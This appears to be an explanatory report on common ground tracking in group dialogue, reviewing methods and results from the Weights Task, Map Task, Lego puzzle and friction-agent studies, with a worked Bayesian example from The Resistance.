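A program that keeps a separate record for the group needs a rule for what goes into it. The obvious rule is to wait until people agree, but agreement is hard to detect because people seldom announce it. They say "yeah" or "okay" and carry on, so the program has to infer whether they agreed, and to what.

*Common ground tracking* is the task of keeping such a record automatically. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, presented it as a neglected counterpart to dialogue state tracking, which follows what a single user wants. Their program takes three steps for each utterance:

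1. It classifies the *move*, which is what the speaker is doing: stating something, accepting it or doubting it.
2. It identifies the proposition that the move is about, such as "the red block weighs 10 grams".
3. It applies fixed rules to update the group's record.

### Three stores

Khebour and colleagues developed the program for the Weights Task, in which three people sit at a table with a balance scale and five coloured blocks. They know from the start that the red block weighs 10 grams and have to work out the rest. The blue block also weighs 10 grams, the green one 20, the purple one 30 and the yellow one 50.

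The program divides the group's record into three stores:

- The *question store* holds what the group still has to settle. It starts with 25 yes-or-no questions, because each of the five blocks could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams.
- The *evidence store* holds propositions that have some evidence in their favour.
- The *fact store* holds propositions that all the participants believe.

This structure adapts the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's *dialogue gameboard*. *Computational Models of Dialogue* (Ginzburg and Fernández, 2009) describes a gameboard as a list of the facts that people treat as shared, the moves they have made and the questions under discussion. When someone asserts p, whether p is true becomes a question under discussion, so the others can still disagree.

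In Ginzburg's theory, each participant has their own gameboard and a store of private information. Two people's gameboards can differ, for example when one person has misheard. Khebour and colleagues added the evidence store but kept only one gameboard for the whole group, so their program cannot represent these differences.

### Evidence first, then belief

The rules for moving propositions between stores come from an evidence-based logic of belief by Johan van Benthem, Eric Pacuit and others. In this logic, a piece of evidence is a set of possible worlds, and one person can have evidence both for and against the same statement. If the scale tips left on one weighing and right on the next, the group has evidence for two incompatible conclusions. Beliefs come from combining compatible pieces of evidence.

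Khebour and colleagues write [E]p for "there is evidence for p", [B]p for "p is believed" and [!p] for "after someone announces p". Applied to a single proposition, their two rules are:

- [!p][E]p: after someone announces p, there is evidence for p.
- [E]p → [!p][B]p: if there is already evidence for p, then after someone announces p again, the group believes it.

The first statement of p therefore puts it in the evidence store, and a second endorsement promotes it to the fact store. In ordinary public announcement logic, one announcement would be enough to establish p.

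The formal definition in the paper doesn't quite achieve this delay, because it still deletes worlds as an ordinary public announcement does. The first announcement would therefore settle the matter. The program avoids this by keeping three lists for each block: the weights that are still possible, those with evidence for them, and those with evidence against them. A statement changes only the evidence lists, while an acceptance deletes weights from the list of possibilities. When only one possible weight remains, it becomes a fact.

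These rules never mention who is speaking. Any two endorsements will do, however many people are at the table.

### The red and blue blocks

Khebour and colleagues illustrate the rules with a short exchange. Participant 3 has just put the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale.

| What happens | Move | Where the proposition ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant 3 says "looks like they're fairly equal" | Statement that red = blue | Evidence store |
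| Participant 1 says "yeah, I suppose" | Acceptance that red = blue | Fact store |
| Participant 3 says that these two blocks are 10 | Statement that red = 10 and blue = 10 | Evidence store |
| Participant 1 says "wait, let's see" | Doubt that red = 10 and blue = 10 | Still in the evidence store |

The doubt in the last row has no effect because the program's rules cover only statements and acceptances. The proposition stays in the evidence store because nobody has accepted it.

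The same example has a different result elsewhere in the paper. The group already knows that the red block weighs 10 grams. Once it accepts that the red and blue blocks weigh the same, the rules imply that the blue block also weighs 10 grams, and this conclusion gets the same status. "Both weigh 10" would then be a fact before Participant 3 said it, and Participant 1 would be doubting something already recorded as settled.

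Participant 1's reaction suggests that leaving it in the evidence store is more accurate. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, since the rules attribute conclusions to people who may not have drawn them. "Yeah, I suppose" may also not have meant that the two weights were exactly equal, since Participant 3 had only said "fairly".

### How well the program did

The experiments used recordings of ten groups, with 1,822 utterances in all. Annotators found a relevant move in only 271 of them: 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts. Two annotators labelled the moves, and an expert settled their disagreements. Even people who can replay the video find it hard to tell when someone has accepted something. The annotators' agreement on moves, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 for deciding which blocks a pronoun referred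 to.

To compare the program's stores with the correct ones, Khebour and colleagues used the *Dice coefficient*. For two sets A and B, it is twice the number of items they have in common, divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the correct fact store contains "red = 10" and "blue = 10", and the correct evidence store contains "green = 20". The program doesn't detect that the group has accepted "blue = 10" and leaves it in the evidence store.

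- For facts, the program has one item, the correct store has two, and they share one. The score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67.
- For evidence, the program has two items, the correct store has one, and they share one. The score is again 0.67.
- For facts and evidence together, both sets contain the same three items, so the score is 1.

A high combined score with low separate scores therefore means that the program found the right propositions but misjudged whether the group had accepted them. That is roughly what happened. These are averages over the ten groups:

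| Store | Words only | All signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Evidence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Facts | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Facts and evidence together | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The combined score of 0.89 depends heavily on the annotators' labels, because the program took each proposition from them and only had to choose the move. When it had to identify the proposition from the words alone, it made mistakes. For example, it turned a guess that green was 20 and that red and blue were each 10 into "red = 50 and green = 20 and purple = 10".

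The other signals were tone of voice, gestures, handling of the blocks and scale, and labels for how each utterance contributed to the teamwork. On average they helped only with facts, where they raised the score in five groups and lowered it in four. The largest gain was in Group 10, whose members often said things like "ten and ten" while pointing. Its score rose from 0 to 0.79, while Group 7's fell from 0.83 to 0.64.

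The move classifier was the weak part. Its F1 score, weighted by how common each move was, was 0.61, while a program that labeled every utterance a statement would score about 0.60 on the same 271 utterances. Such a program would never add anything to the fact store, so the classifier had learned something about acceptance, but not much. It often labeled "yeah" as acceptance when the speaker was making a new claim, and it labeled "so okay" as a statement when the speaker was agreeing.

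### Tracking a group live

In these tests, people had transcribed the speech, labelled the gestures and selected the relevant utterances in advance. VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built a version, *TRACE*, that does all of this while the group is working. It transcribes speech, recognises the blocks on camera and detects where people point. If someone points at the purple block and says "that's more than 20", the program replaces "that" with "purple block" before looking for a proposition. When someone says only "yeah", it links the reply to the last proposition anyone stated.

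TRACE also moves a proposition from the fact store back to the evidence store when someone doubts it. This is a sensible addition, since people do reopen questions they have settled.

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested TRACE on four of the ten groups and compared it with the words-only results of the earlier program. Averaged over the four groups, the Dice scores were:

| Store | Earlier program, input prepared by people | TRACE, live |
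| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Evidence | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Facts | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Facts and evidence together | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The live fact score was zero in three of the four groups. The scoring may make this look slightly worse than it is. VanderHoeven and colleagues, at least in their demonstration video, gave a score of zero whenever the correct store and the program's store were both empty, even though an empty store was correct.

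The researchers then replaced one automatic input at a time with the correct version to measure how much each recogniser's errors lowered the score. The combined score for facts and evidence rose from 0.33 to 0.42 with correct transcripts, 0.43 with correct pointing and 0.35 with correct block positions. They consider speech recognition the most promising part to improve, but on this measure pointing mattered just as much. TRACE estimates gaze from the direction of each person's nose and uses it only as a secondary clue. The researchers did not test gaze in this way, so the effect of its errors is unknown.

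No single correction brings the score close to 0.93. The live program also has to find propositions by itself and recognise the roughly 85% of utterances that contain no relevant move. Its errors also compound. In the demonstration, someone says "okay, I guess this one's 10" while pointing at the red block. The program finds the right proposition but misclassifies the utterance as an acceptance. Because nobody has stated the proposition before, the evidence store contains nothing to promote, and the program does nothing with the claim.

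Both programs rely on BERT, a small, old language model, so newer models might well do better. In an earlier test that VanderHoeven and colleagues cite, GPT-4o scored between 0.32 and 0.84 on facts in the same four groups, but people had already marked the acceptances. Recognising acceptance is the harder problem, and better speech recognition would solve only part of it.

### What two people's agreement says about a third

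Participant 2 says nothing in the exchange about the red and blue blocks, yet the program puts "red = blue" in a store defined as what all the participants believe. It therefore treats this as a mutual belief, in the sense used earlier, on evidence from two of the three participants.

In this case the claim is probably right, because the weighing was public. Everyone at the table can see the scale balance and can see the others looking at it, so the result may even be common belief. The "yeah" adds little evidence. If Participant 3 had instead proposed taking a break and Participant 1 had agreed, nobody would know what Participant 2 thought.

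Even if Participant 2 privately agreed, the belief would be mutual but not yet common, because the other two could not tell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement becomes common ground between a speaker and a listener only if both take it as common ground that the speaker is sincere and that the listener trusts what the speaker says. With two listeners, it must be evident to everyone that both trust what the speaker says, but the rule of two endorsements checks only one listener's trust.

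A "yeah" is weak evidence even of what the speaker accepts. *Grounding* is the exchange of evidence by which people establish that something has been understood and accepted, but people often understand a statement without accepting it. In Ginzburg and Fernández's theory, "mmh" means only that the listener has understood. "Yeah" can mean the same, or it can be a polite way to let someone finish. The move labels in the Weights Task have no category for a "yeah" that doesn't signal acceptance, so a program has to either treat it as acceptance or ignore it.

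Silence sometimes amounts to assent. Eshghi and Healey studied recorded group conversations in *Collective Contexts in Conversation* and found that someone who responds and someone who stays silent can end up with the same shared context. They call this "grounding by proxy", because one person responds on behalf of another. When a couple arranges dinner with a friend, for example, one of them can usually answer for both. The effect depends on people acting as a coalition, so a tracker would have to work out who speaks for whom before treating silence as assent.

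Without such a reason, a tracker should treat silence as unknown. *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to an assistant that joins a team partway through a project and writes a briefing from the team's messages. Its instructions require it to distinguish an update that someone posted from one that the team acknowledged, and an offer to do a job from an accepted responsibility. It must not treat a missing acknowledgement as evidence of either ignorance or agreement.

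On artificial work histories, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each recovered about two-thirds of the points about a team's past decisions, positions and responsibilities. They recovered only about a third of the points about upcoming problems, such as a colleague still working to an old deadline. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini left the section on unacknowledged updates empty in 197 of 289 briefings, although some of those histories may have had none to report. These scores don't penalise extra claims, so they don't measure how often a model reports agreement that never happened.

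### When everyone says yes to different things

People can also agree aloud while understanding the same words differently. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some software. The engineer agrees and spends the week on PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system written in the language Lua. A tracker would record a statement and a clear acceptance, even though the two have accepted different propositions.

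The Weights Task largely avoids this problem, because "blue = 10" leaves little room for interpretation. Ordinary meetings don't. Liu and colleagues tested for hidden disagreements in 18 real meetings with 43 participants:

1. A model read the transcript and wrote multiple-choice questions about what the participants had agreed.
2. Each participant answered the questions separately.
3. Where answers differed, the participants judged whether this was a real disagreement that they had not already discussed.

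A small model trained for this task found 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. Together with a third model, they found 87 distinct confirmed disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. A pointed question may occasionally create a disagreement by making people choose between options they had never considered. But the participants confirmed these disagreements themselves, so this is the best evidence here that an agreeable conversation does not reliably show what people have accepted.

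A tracker can't solve this by reading the transcript more carefully. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 49.5% on artificial two-person dialogues with planted disagreements, and 82.0% when Liu and colleagues also gave it each person's private aims and unstated assumptions. Most of the missing information was not in the dialogue, so the practical way to get it is to ask the participants.

### How strict the rule should be

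Other researchers have tried different rules for the Weights Task and similar problems. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) instructs GPT-4o to count only what all the participants state or clearly agree on, and not to infer agreement. Under that rule, "red = blue" stays out of the record until Participant 2 speaks. This keeps out false agreement but also leaves out things that everyone can plainly see. With only 61 acceptances in 1,822 utterances, the fact store would stay nearly empty.

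A better solution is to record each person's agreement when there is evidence for it. Khebour and colleagues suggest giving each speaker a separate store as a future improvement, which would bring their program closer to Ginzburg's original theory. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) records who accepted each proposition, and when someone expresses doubt about it, temporarily removes only that person from the proposition's record.

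With such a record, the tracker can note that Participant 1 accepted Participant 3's statement that "red = blue" with some hesitation, and that Participant 2 saw the scale but said nothing. An assistant could rely on this when suggesting which block to weigh next, since a mistake would require one more weighing. Before submitting the group's final answer, it should ask Participant 2 whether they agree.

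## Common ground when participants hold different information

Everyone doing the Weights Task can see the same scale, so a record of who accepted "red = blue" usually captures what the group has settled. That kind of record fails when people see different things. Suppose Ana's map shows two parked vans and Ben's shows only one of them. Ana tells Ben to go to the parked van, and he says okay and heads for the one on his map, but Ana meant the other. Like the technical lead and the engineer in the Torch example, they have agreed on the words but not on the meaning, and a single group record can hold only one of the two destinations. The tracker therefore needs to store what *each speaker* thinks the group has established.

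### Labelling both sides of a conversation

Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, built a dataset on this principle from unscripted conversations between close friends or relatives. Annotators split each utterance into propositions and labelled whether each speaker believed each proposition was certainly true, possibly true or certainly false, or expressed no belief about it. They then labelled whether the proposition was newly added to each speaker's common ground, already there, or rejected.

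In one conversation, A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", meaning living in comfort, and B answers "No. Not really."

| Point in the conversation | Proposition | A's belief | B's belief | Status in each common ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's question | B has been living in comfort | Possibly true | Certainly false | Undecided for both |
| B's reply | B has been living in comfort | Certainly false | Certainly false | Rejected for both |
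| B's reply | B has not been living in comfort | Certainly true | Certainly true | Added for both |

B's belief in the first row is inferred from B's later reply, which shows that B already held it. B can't treat it as common ground at that point, because A doesn't know the answer yet. A live tracker can't read ahead, so it would have to leave B's belief blank until B replies.

Pairs of annotators agreed reasonably well on these labels, with Cohen's kappa between 0.58 and 0.87. The first version of the dataset covers four conversations and 1,295 propositions. About 78% of its common ground labels are "newly added" and only 7% are "rejected". The two speakers' records usually match, so these chats between friends about their lives provide few examples of the divergence that separate records are meant to capture.

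### What the speaker meant and what the listener understood

The HCRC Map Task, recorded in 1991, contains 128 dialogues in which a *giver* describes a route to a *follower*, who has to draw it on a slightly different map. Neither can see the other's map. Some landmarks are missing from one map, some have different names on the two maps, and some, such as parked vans, appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

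Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, recorded two things for every mention of a landmark: the one the speaker meant and the one the listener took it to be. The labelling goes through five questions in order:

1. Is the speaker only asking whether such a landmark exists?
2. Does the conversation show how the listener took the expression?
3. Did the listener take it up without asking for a repetition or clarification?
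4. Did the listener connect it with a particular landmark?
5. Is that landmark missing from the listener's own map, so that they have to imagine it?

A mention is *aligned* if both people have the same landmark in mind, *misunderstood* if they have different ones, and *pending* if the listener hasn't settled on one.

In one dialogue, the giver's map has two vast meadows and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks whether it is a vast meadow, and the giver confirms. They have agreed on the words but have different places in mind. The follower then says that the meadow is just below the blacksmith's, which fits the upper one, and the giver goes along with that, so both now mean the upper meadow. Later the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower can't find it.

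Of the 13,077 mentions, 72.1% were aligned, 26.0% pending and 1.8% misunderstood. The rate of misunderstanding was 12.0% for landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map and 0.2% for those identical on both maps. People therefore generally avoid this kind of error, and a tracker can predict where they will make it.

The true rate may be somewhat higher, because GPT-5 could see both maps when it labelled the mentions. A person who checked 504 of the mentions found at least one error in 5.6%. In another dialogue, the giver mistook the finish for the start, so the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation, and GPT-5 missed it. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5 seeing both maps, which makes it overestimate how much each participant knows.

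*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) used the same labels to follow each landmark through a whole dialogue. Participants reached alignment and then lost it in 38.9% of the sequences for landmarks that appeared twice on one map, compared with 9.9% for identical landmarks. They had usually repaired the original problem, but the same name still fitted two places. A tracker should therefore keep a record that there are two vast meadows, for example, even after the participants have agreed on one.

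### Three directors and a builder

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, mentioned in the previous section for its record of who accepted what, describes a task for four participants. Three *directors* each have a tablet showing one side of a Lego structure, but they don't know which side it is. A *builder* has the blocks but no picture. The directors have to tell the builder how to make one 3×3×3 structure that fits all three views. Only the builder may touch the blocks, so nobody can solve the puzzle alone.

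The researchers recorded 33 groups and annotated ten. Nine of those ten finished in about seven minutes on average. The tenth, Group 7, took almost 54 minutes and built something that didn't match the views. Annotators labelled what people said, where they pointed, which blocks the builder moved, and whether each person accepted, doubted or denied each proposition.

A program then works out the common ground from three axioms. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, write them formally for a participant a and a proposition p:

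- SEE_a p → B_a p: people believe what they see.
- DO_a p → B_a p: people believe that their own actions have happened.
- SAY_a p → B_a p: people believe what they say.

These are reasonable assumptions about people cooperating on a puzzle, though the last would be useless in the spy game. When at least two participants accept the same proposition at the same time, the program creates a common ground label that names them. Four people can form 11 such subgroups. Suppose the proposition is that a small green block belongs on a small red one in the second layer:

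| What happens | Who the label names |
| --- | --- |
| Director 1 says that the green block goes on the red one | No label yet |
| The builder puts it there | Director 1, builder |
| Director 2 says that this looks right | Director 1, Director 2, builder |
| Director 2 has second thoughts | Director 1, builder |
| Director 2 checks the tablet and accepts it again | Director 1, Director 2, builder |
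| Director 3 says that the green block is not on the red one | Label deleted |

A denial goes further than a doubt and deletes the shared belief for everyone. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* compares a denial to taking a block off the structure. This treatment suits a record of the group's current plan better than a record of beliefs, since Director 1 may still be looking at a picture with the green block on the red one. The label also requires only that its members accept the proposition, so in this report's terms it stands for mutual rather than common belief. The notation also doesn't distinguish a block's current position, which anyone at the table may see, from where it should go, which they have to agree on.

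### Four tests on the puzzle

The researchers compared the axioms with three language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5-mini. They used GPT-5 when GPT-5-mini left out part of its answer. In three of the experiments, the task was to predict the structure on the table. In the fourth, the models listed the group's shared beliefs, and the researchers compared these lists with the output of the axioms. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between two sets. Each cell shows the average over turns on the left and the score at the end of the dialogue on the right.

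| Experiment | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 | Axioms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the structure from the builder's actions | 0.219 / 0.049 | 0.276 / 0.107 | 0.382 / 0.159 | – |
| Predict the structure from speech, gestures and actions | 0.118 / 0.471 | 0.139 / 0.668 | 0.029 / 0.250 | – |
| Predict the structure from the common ground the axioms produce | – | – | – | 0.062 / 0.369 |
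| Match the common ground the axioms produce | 0.140 / 0.221 | 0.115 / 0.138 | 0.288 / 0.363 | – |

With the full annotations, GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 scored 0.250 for overlap with the final structure, while the axioms scored 0.369. This is weak evidence in favour of the axioms, because the difference was not statistically significant and both scores varied widely between groups, from 0.167 to 0.889 for the axioms and from 0 to 0.696 for GPT-5-mini/GPT-5. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 0.668 and beat the axioms in all nine groups. Llama-3.2-3B also did better than the axioms on average. GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 had been the best of the three models when it saw only the builder's actions, so its scores of zero in two groups may reflect difficulty with the task's format more than difficulty with the puzzle.

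Qwen3-4B's score on the final predictions rose from 0.107 with actions alone to 0.668 with the full annotations, which include speech and gestures, but some of the gain probably comes from an easier answer format. With actions alone, the models had to fill in a three-by-three grid of blocks for each director's view, whereas with the full annotations they listed which block was next to or on top of which.

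The structure is also an imperfect stand-in for common ground, because a builder can try a block somewhere before anyone has agreed to that placement, and a director can believe something about a block that isn't on the table yet.

The fourth experiment has a more basic problem, because its answer key came from the axioms and not from people's judgements of what the group shared. A low score shows that a model and the axioms disagreed, but not which was wrong. In Group 7, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini/GPT-5 matched the axioms perfectly. That group was so confused that there was little common ground to find, and the models correctly listed little or none. Recognising that a group has agreed on almost nothing is useful, but much easier than identifying what a successful group has agreed on.

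### Mistaking what people could share for what they do share

An assistant that can see everybody's information faces a further temptation, which is to assume that the participants have made the connections it can make. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested this on the map dialogues with models that accept both text and images. Given a dialogue and one marked expression, such as "the parked van", the model had to say whether the giver and follower had the same landmark in mind. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it could read from the start of the dialogue to the end of the current stretch of the route:

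| What the model saw besides the dialogue | Said that they matched | Correct when they did match | Correct when they did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| The giver's map only | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| A written account of how the maps differ | 71.6% | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Two blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

The maps improved the model's overall performance by making it much more likely to predict that the two people understood each other, even when they didn't. A written description of the maps had almost the same effect and blank images had the opposite effect, so the cause is the maps' information rather than the presence of images. The model seems to treat a landmark's appearance on the maps as evidence that both people have it in mind. It also became less well calibrated on mismatched cases, where the average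 gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.235 without maps to 0.403 with both maps.

The effect of maps varied among the other models. Maps also made Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B more likely to report agreement, but they made Qwen3-VL-4B more cautious. Gemma-3-12B rarely answered yes, whatever it was shown. All five were open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the Gemma models had some difficulty reading the maps, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The answer key also came from GPT-5's labels, which themselves lean towards agreement.

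One remedy is to consider each map separately, much as SimToM filters a story down to what one character knows. Zhu and colleagues had a model identify the landmark an expression referred to on the giver's map, then on the follower's map, and flagged a problem if the answers differed. Their 200 test expressions included 13 misunderstandings that the participants soon repaired. With this method, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma-4-31B both flagged all 13. Given both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma-4-31B only 5.

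This is promising, particularly for the smaller model, but the measure doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged every expression would also have caught all 13. Zhu and colleagues report a more striking result from another test, in which GPT-5's F1 score was 0.69 higher with only the giver's map than with both, but the questions differed between the two conditions. With one map, GPT-5 only had to say whether the expression fitted more than one landmark on it, which requires no judgement about the follower.

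### Asking a group to think again

Once a tracker has found a hidden disagreement, an assistant can bring it to the group's attention. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does this by adding *friction*, a remark that slows the group down so that people re-examine an assumption. The assistant responds to a *frictive state*, in which one participant believes a proposition relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. The state matters if it delays the task or puts it at risk. The assistant need not take sides. In a puzzle about which cards to turn over, it might ask what the group would learn from turning over the 4.

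Obiso and colleagues turn friction into a number. In its simplest form, a proposition's friction for a participant is the share of the worlds they leave open in which it is false:

Friction = 1 − (open worlds in which p is true / all open worlds)

After the failed mission in the spy game, Ben is a spy in all three worlds Ana considers possible, so "Ben is a spy" has a friction of 0 for her. He is a spy in three of Cara's five worlds, so the friction for her is 0.4. The fuller version of the measure also excludes worlds that don't fit the available evidence.

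To test the idea, Obiso and colleagues represented beliefs in the Weights Task as lists of numbers and predicted the quietest participant's final beliefs from what the others said. For three of the four groups, the typical error was between 2 and 3 grams. But every group ended with the same correct weights, so a program that ignored the conversation and always gave those weights would have made no error. The test doesn't show that the method works when participants end up with different beliefs.

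### Training a friction agent

People rarely challenge each other in this way, so recorded conversations contain few examples to learn from. In DeliData, a collection of 500 group chats about the card puzzle, there are about three and a half such questions per group. Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o generate the training data:

1. GPT-4o reads part of a dialogue and describes the frictive state.
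2. It writes several possible interventions and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers pair a high-scoring intervention with a low-scoring one.
4. They train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs, 68,618 of them for the card puzzle.

Write x for the dialogue, φ for the description of the frictive state, and f_w and f_l for the preferred and rejected interventions. The training compares the new model π with its starting version π_ref:

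ΔR = log[π(f_w | φ, x) / π_ref(f_w | φ, x)] − log[π(f_l | φ, x) / π_ref(f_l | φ, x)]

ΔR measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred intervention when the model is given φ, a description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same shift without φ. The method minimises (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))², which pushes the sum of the two terms towards 1/β. Training on both terms teaches the model to respond to a disagreement with or without a description. It needs to work without one because in use it receives only the dialogue.

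In 75.7% of comparisons on the card puzzle and 90.9% on the original Weights Task dialogues, GPT-4o preferred the resulting interventions to those of a model trained only to imitate good examples. The best competing method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same kind of pairs, scored 70.8% and 89.0%. GPT-4o also generated the training data, and no group responded to the interventions, so these figures show only GPT-4o's preference and not whether the interventions helped anyone.

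### When the group doesn't take the advice

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* let the conversations continue. In 50 dialogues per task, copies of GPT-4o-mini played the participants, and the trained agent intervened on each of ten turns. In the card puzzle, the group sees cards such as D, A, 4 and 7 and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7.

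The motivation was that participants don't always adopt an assistant's suggestions as given. If it suggests turning over an odd-numbered card, someone may add the 7 to the group's choice but leave the 4 in, so the answer is still wrong. The paper proves that DPO and similar methods are optimal only if suggestions take effect unmodified. To test a strong form of resistance, it added a condition in which participants were told to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it.

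| Training method | Card puzzle solved, usual condition | Card puzzle solved, resistant participants | Weights Task score, usual condition | Weights Task score, resistant participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction training | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.58 | 7.82 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.91 | 5.33 |
| Copying successful dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.81 | 3.84 |
| Imitating preferred interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.57 | 3.49 |

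The Weights Task score is the number of propositions the group agreed on, with a penalty for incorrect ones. The agent with friction training did best on the card puzzle in both conditions. On the Weights Task, it scored below two of the other agents in the usual condition but far above them when participants resisted.

Oddly, groups did better when they were told to ignore the advice. Acknowledging a question may have been enough to make the simulated participants reason more carefully, or the instruction may have changed how GPT-4o-mini played its role. The results compare trained agents only with one another, and including groups with no agent would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The proof doesn't explain the advantage either, because the friction formula has no term for how participants respond.

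Simulated groups are also a doubtful test of how much people would resist the assistant. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) found that groups of language models rarely show disagreement, tension or antagonism and tend to reach polite agreement. Real participants might argue with the assistant or grow tired of it. The published version of *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* identifies trials with people as the next step.

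People are likely to care how often an agent asks these questions. The simulated agent intervened on every turn, whereas people in DeliData ask this kind of question about once in ten messages. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and suggest a minimum gap between interventions or a separate check that the task is at risk. *ProACT* (2026) similarly calls for intervention only when a disagreement blocks the group, for example by hiding a trade-off, leaving a plan too vague or shutting out someone's view. In the map dialogues, an assistant could stay quiet when one person says "old mill" and the other says "mill wheel" for the same spot, but it should speak up when the route passes one of two vast meadows and the follower has just said "okay".

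## Game rules as premises for inference

In the map and Lego tasks, people form different beliefs because they see different things. In The Resistance, all five players see the same failure card but form different beliefs because each combines it with knowledge of their own secret role. The rules connect the card to the roles, so a tracker without them can record that a mission failed but can't infer what anyone learned from it.

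### What one failure card reveals

Bayes' theorem describes how an event should change a belief. Let w be a possible state of the game, here a pair of spies, and let e be the event:

P(w | e) = P(e | w) P(w) / Σ P(e | w′) P(w′)

P(w) is the probability of the state before the event, P(e | w) is the probability of the event in that state, and the sum runs over all possible states. The rule "exactly two players are spies" determines which states are possible, and the rule "only spies may play a failure card" limits P(e | w). The rules don't fully determine P(e | w), because a spy may also play a success card.

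Suppose spies always play failure and everyone takes this for granted. Ana and Ben go on a mission, and exactly one failure card appears.

- **Ana** again leaves open only the three pairs that include Ben but not her. She is certain that he is a spy, and gives Cara, Dan and Eve a 1/3 chance each of being his partner.
- **Dan** is loyal, so he starts with the six pairs that exclude him. Ana and Ben together would have produced two failure cards, and Cara and Eve would have produced none. Four pairs remain. Ana is in two of them and Ben is in the other two, so each has a 1/2 chance of being a spy.
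- **The group** can conclude that exactly one of Ana and Ben is a spy. This is true in every pair that anyone still considers possible, and in every pair that anyone thinks someone else might consider possible, so it is common belief.

Before the mission, Dan gave Ana and Ben each a 1/2 chance of being a spy, and those probabilities haven't changed. But he has learned that exactly one of them is a spy. A tracker that stored only a suspicion score for each player would not record this.

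### When a player has the rule wrong

Now suppose Dan has misread the rules and thinks loyal players can also play failure, and do so half the time. Two loyal players would then produce exactly one failure card half the time, so Cara and Eve are again a possible pair of spies. If one team member is a spy, the spy always plays failure and the loyal player plays success half the time, so the chance of exactly one failure card is also 1/2. Dan is left with five equally likely pairs, and in four of them exactly one of Ana and Ben is a spy.

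| What Dan assumes | Exactly one of Ana and Ben is a spy | At least one of them is | Ana, Ben (each) | Cara, Eve (each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the mission | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only spies can fail, and they always do | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spies always fail; loyal players fail half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only spies can fail, and they do so half the time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

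Dan's mistake lowers his probability for the group's conclusion from 1 to 0.8. It also makes him suspect the two players who stayed at home more than the two whose mission failed. In the last row, he understands the rule but expects spies to hold back half the time. His probability for "exactly one" is again 0.8, but now he is more suspicious of the two whose mission failed. A tracker therefore needs separate records of what a player thinks the rules are and how that player expects others to behave under them.

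The mistake can also mislead the other players. If Dan leads the next mission, which takes three players, he might propose himself, Ana and Ben. He thinks this team has a one-in-five chance of containing no spies, which is as high as the chance for any other team that includes him. Anyone who knows the rules can see that the team must include a spy, so they may take the proposal as a sign that Dan is one.

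The group's conclusion can also fail to be common belief even when nobody has made a mistake. If Dan understands the rules but Cara thinks he may have misread them, all five players still believe that exactly one of Ana and Ben is a spy. But Cara isn't sure that Dan believes it, so the belief is only mutual. A public event leads to common belief in a conclusion only if the players also have common belief in the rule and in how people act under it. Cubitt and Sugden added this assumption to Lewis's account by assuming that everyone draws the same conclusions from an event.

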